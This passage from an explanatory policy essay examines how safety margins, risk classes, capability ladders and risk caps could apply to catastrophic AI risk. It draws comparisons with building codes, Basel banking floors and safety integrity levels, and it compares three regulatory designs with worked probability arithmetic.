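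However, the flaws may not be independent. Mehta points out that AI companies share evaluation suites, cloud providers and outside tools. If two teams use the same flawed test, the second adds little protection, so the independence of reviewers matters more here than their number.

Gross errors similarly limit the value of extra strength in buildings. For AI, a margin helps if the argument understates the danger by a moderate factor, but not if the argument has missed the route by which the catastrophe happens.

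### Who chooses the class, and on what scale?

If a higher class brings a larger margin, developers have a reason to put their systems in a lower one. With a σ of 2.3, moving down one class in the earlier example would reduce the required margin by a factor of 4.3. Ziosi and colleagues list strategic misclassification as an unsolved problem for AI rules. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have a similar incentive to produce low estimates of risk, and can hide the bias in many uncertain assumptions. They suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure.

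Companies can also choose too low a class by accident. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that many frameworks do not say whether they assess a model by itself or as used by an expert attacker. A company that tests its model only with novices may underestimate the risk.

Banking offers a partial remedy. Banks may use their own models to calculate the risk of their assets, which determines how much capital they must hold, and some chose assumptions that produced low results. Under the latest Basel rules, the international standards for banks, a bank's figure for its risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method, even if its own model gives less. Mehta proposes standard rating tables for AI as a similar floor, along with outside audits and publication of both ratings. If the standard rating required 1,000 hours of testing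 and the company's own rating required 400, a floor at the banks' percentage would require 725.

A multiplier also needs a scale on which doubling has a clear meaning, as it does for the load on a beam. Doubling a model's test score does not necessarily double the danger. Anterola and colleagues report that raising a model's budget in the simulated attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A company could therefore gain an apparent margin by testing with a smaller budget. The companies' thresholds also differ, since Google DeepMind's measure added harm and OpenAI's measure ability.

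Large margins on a success rate soon become impractical to test. If a model would be intolerable at a 50% success rate, a margin of 22 lowers the limit to 2.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that limit, testers would need about 130 attempts without a success. A margin of 1,200 would require more than 7,000 such attempts. In practice, the limit would become a ban on any success, which is close to the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose for other reasons.

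A ladder of abilities avoids some of these problems. Anterola and colleagues propose steps for helping with a multi-stage attack, finding software flaws independently, and breaking into well-defended systems without human help. Regulators could require action one step earlier where the possible harm is worse. This would be easier to check than a multiplier, but the steps have no fixed size, so nobody could calculate how much acting one step earlier lowered the probability of a catastrophe.

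### Three designs

The simplest design uses one limit and one margin for every catastrophe. The AI Futures Project has proposed a similar cap on the existential risk from each leading AI company, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. With only one class, companies could not choose a lower one. But a company that stayed at this cap for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, more than 10,000 times the American guideline for a large release of radioactivity from a reactor. Five such companies would together have a 45% chance.

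A stricter cap could take much longer to meet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company whose most capable AI, without any protection, would pose 57 times the risk allowed by a cap of about 1% a month. If all of the company's computing power went to safety research, the risk would halve about every 2.9 months, so meeting the cap would take at least 17 months. Gan allows 30 months for development, to stop a rival from overtaking the company. By the same arithmetic, a cap ten times stricter would take about 27 months, and one 100 times stricter would take about 37, longer than the time available. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

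In the second design, the margin grows with severity. Mehta proposes a continuous version for AI that companies use internally. A system's score is the computing power used to train it, multiplied by ratings from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and its reach. A higher score or too little testing leads to more testing, more audits and tighter restrictions. An hour of testing through the public interface counts one fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model. The requirements therefore respond to uncertainty as well as severity, unlike a fixed importance factor.

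Mehta's score rates each system's autonomy against the most autonomous system so far, so an older system's rating falls when a more autonomous one appears, even though the older system is as dangerous as before. Mehta acknowledges that the proposal could give false assurance because it builds estimates on other estimates.

The third design adds independent checks at each step and ends in a halt. Safety integrity levels, which engineers use for equipment such as car electronics, are a partial precedent because they specify how much risk reduction a system needs. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in the AI companies' levels, but note that integrity levels are usually backed by industry standards, which AI still lacks.

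The table compares the designs for a severe catastrophe. For illustration only, it uses a 10% chance that a safety argument is flawed, a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, and independent checks that find four-fifths of the flaws.

| Design | Calculated probability | Chance of an undetected flaw | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed margin | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| Margin stepped by severity | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1.1 in 1,000 |
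| Stepped margin with independent checks | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.3 in 1,000 |

A tenfold stricter calculation alone reduces the total risk by only 43%. Keeping the fixed margin and adding the checks would be almost as effective, with a total of 1.2 in 1,000. Doing both reduces the total by 84%. The ranking could change if the checks missed most flaws, or if the calculated risk were much larger than the risk from flaws.

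The same calculation shows when a developer has to stop. Even with the checks, undetected flaws contribute 2 in 10,000 to the probability of failure. If the tolerable probability is 1 in 100,000, no margin is large enough to reach it. The developer has to find more flaws, limit the damage a flaw could do, or stop. JCSS likewise accepts that some structures with extreme consequences should not be built.

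Pausing training does not remove all the risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a more capable model from the danger of running the present one. A pause removes the first danger only while it lasts, and the second continues for as long as the model is in use, so the top step may also have to restrict a model that the company already runs. A company that pauses alone may also lose its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival could catch up within about a year, so a longer pause would need the rival's agreement.
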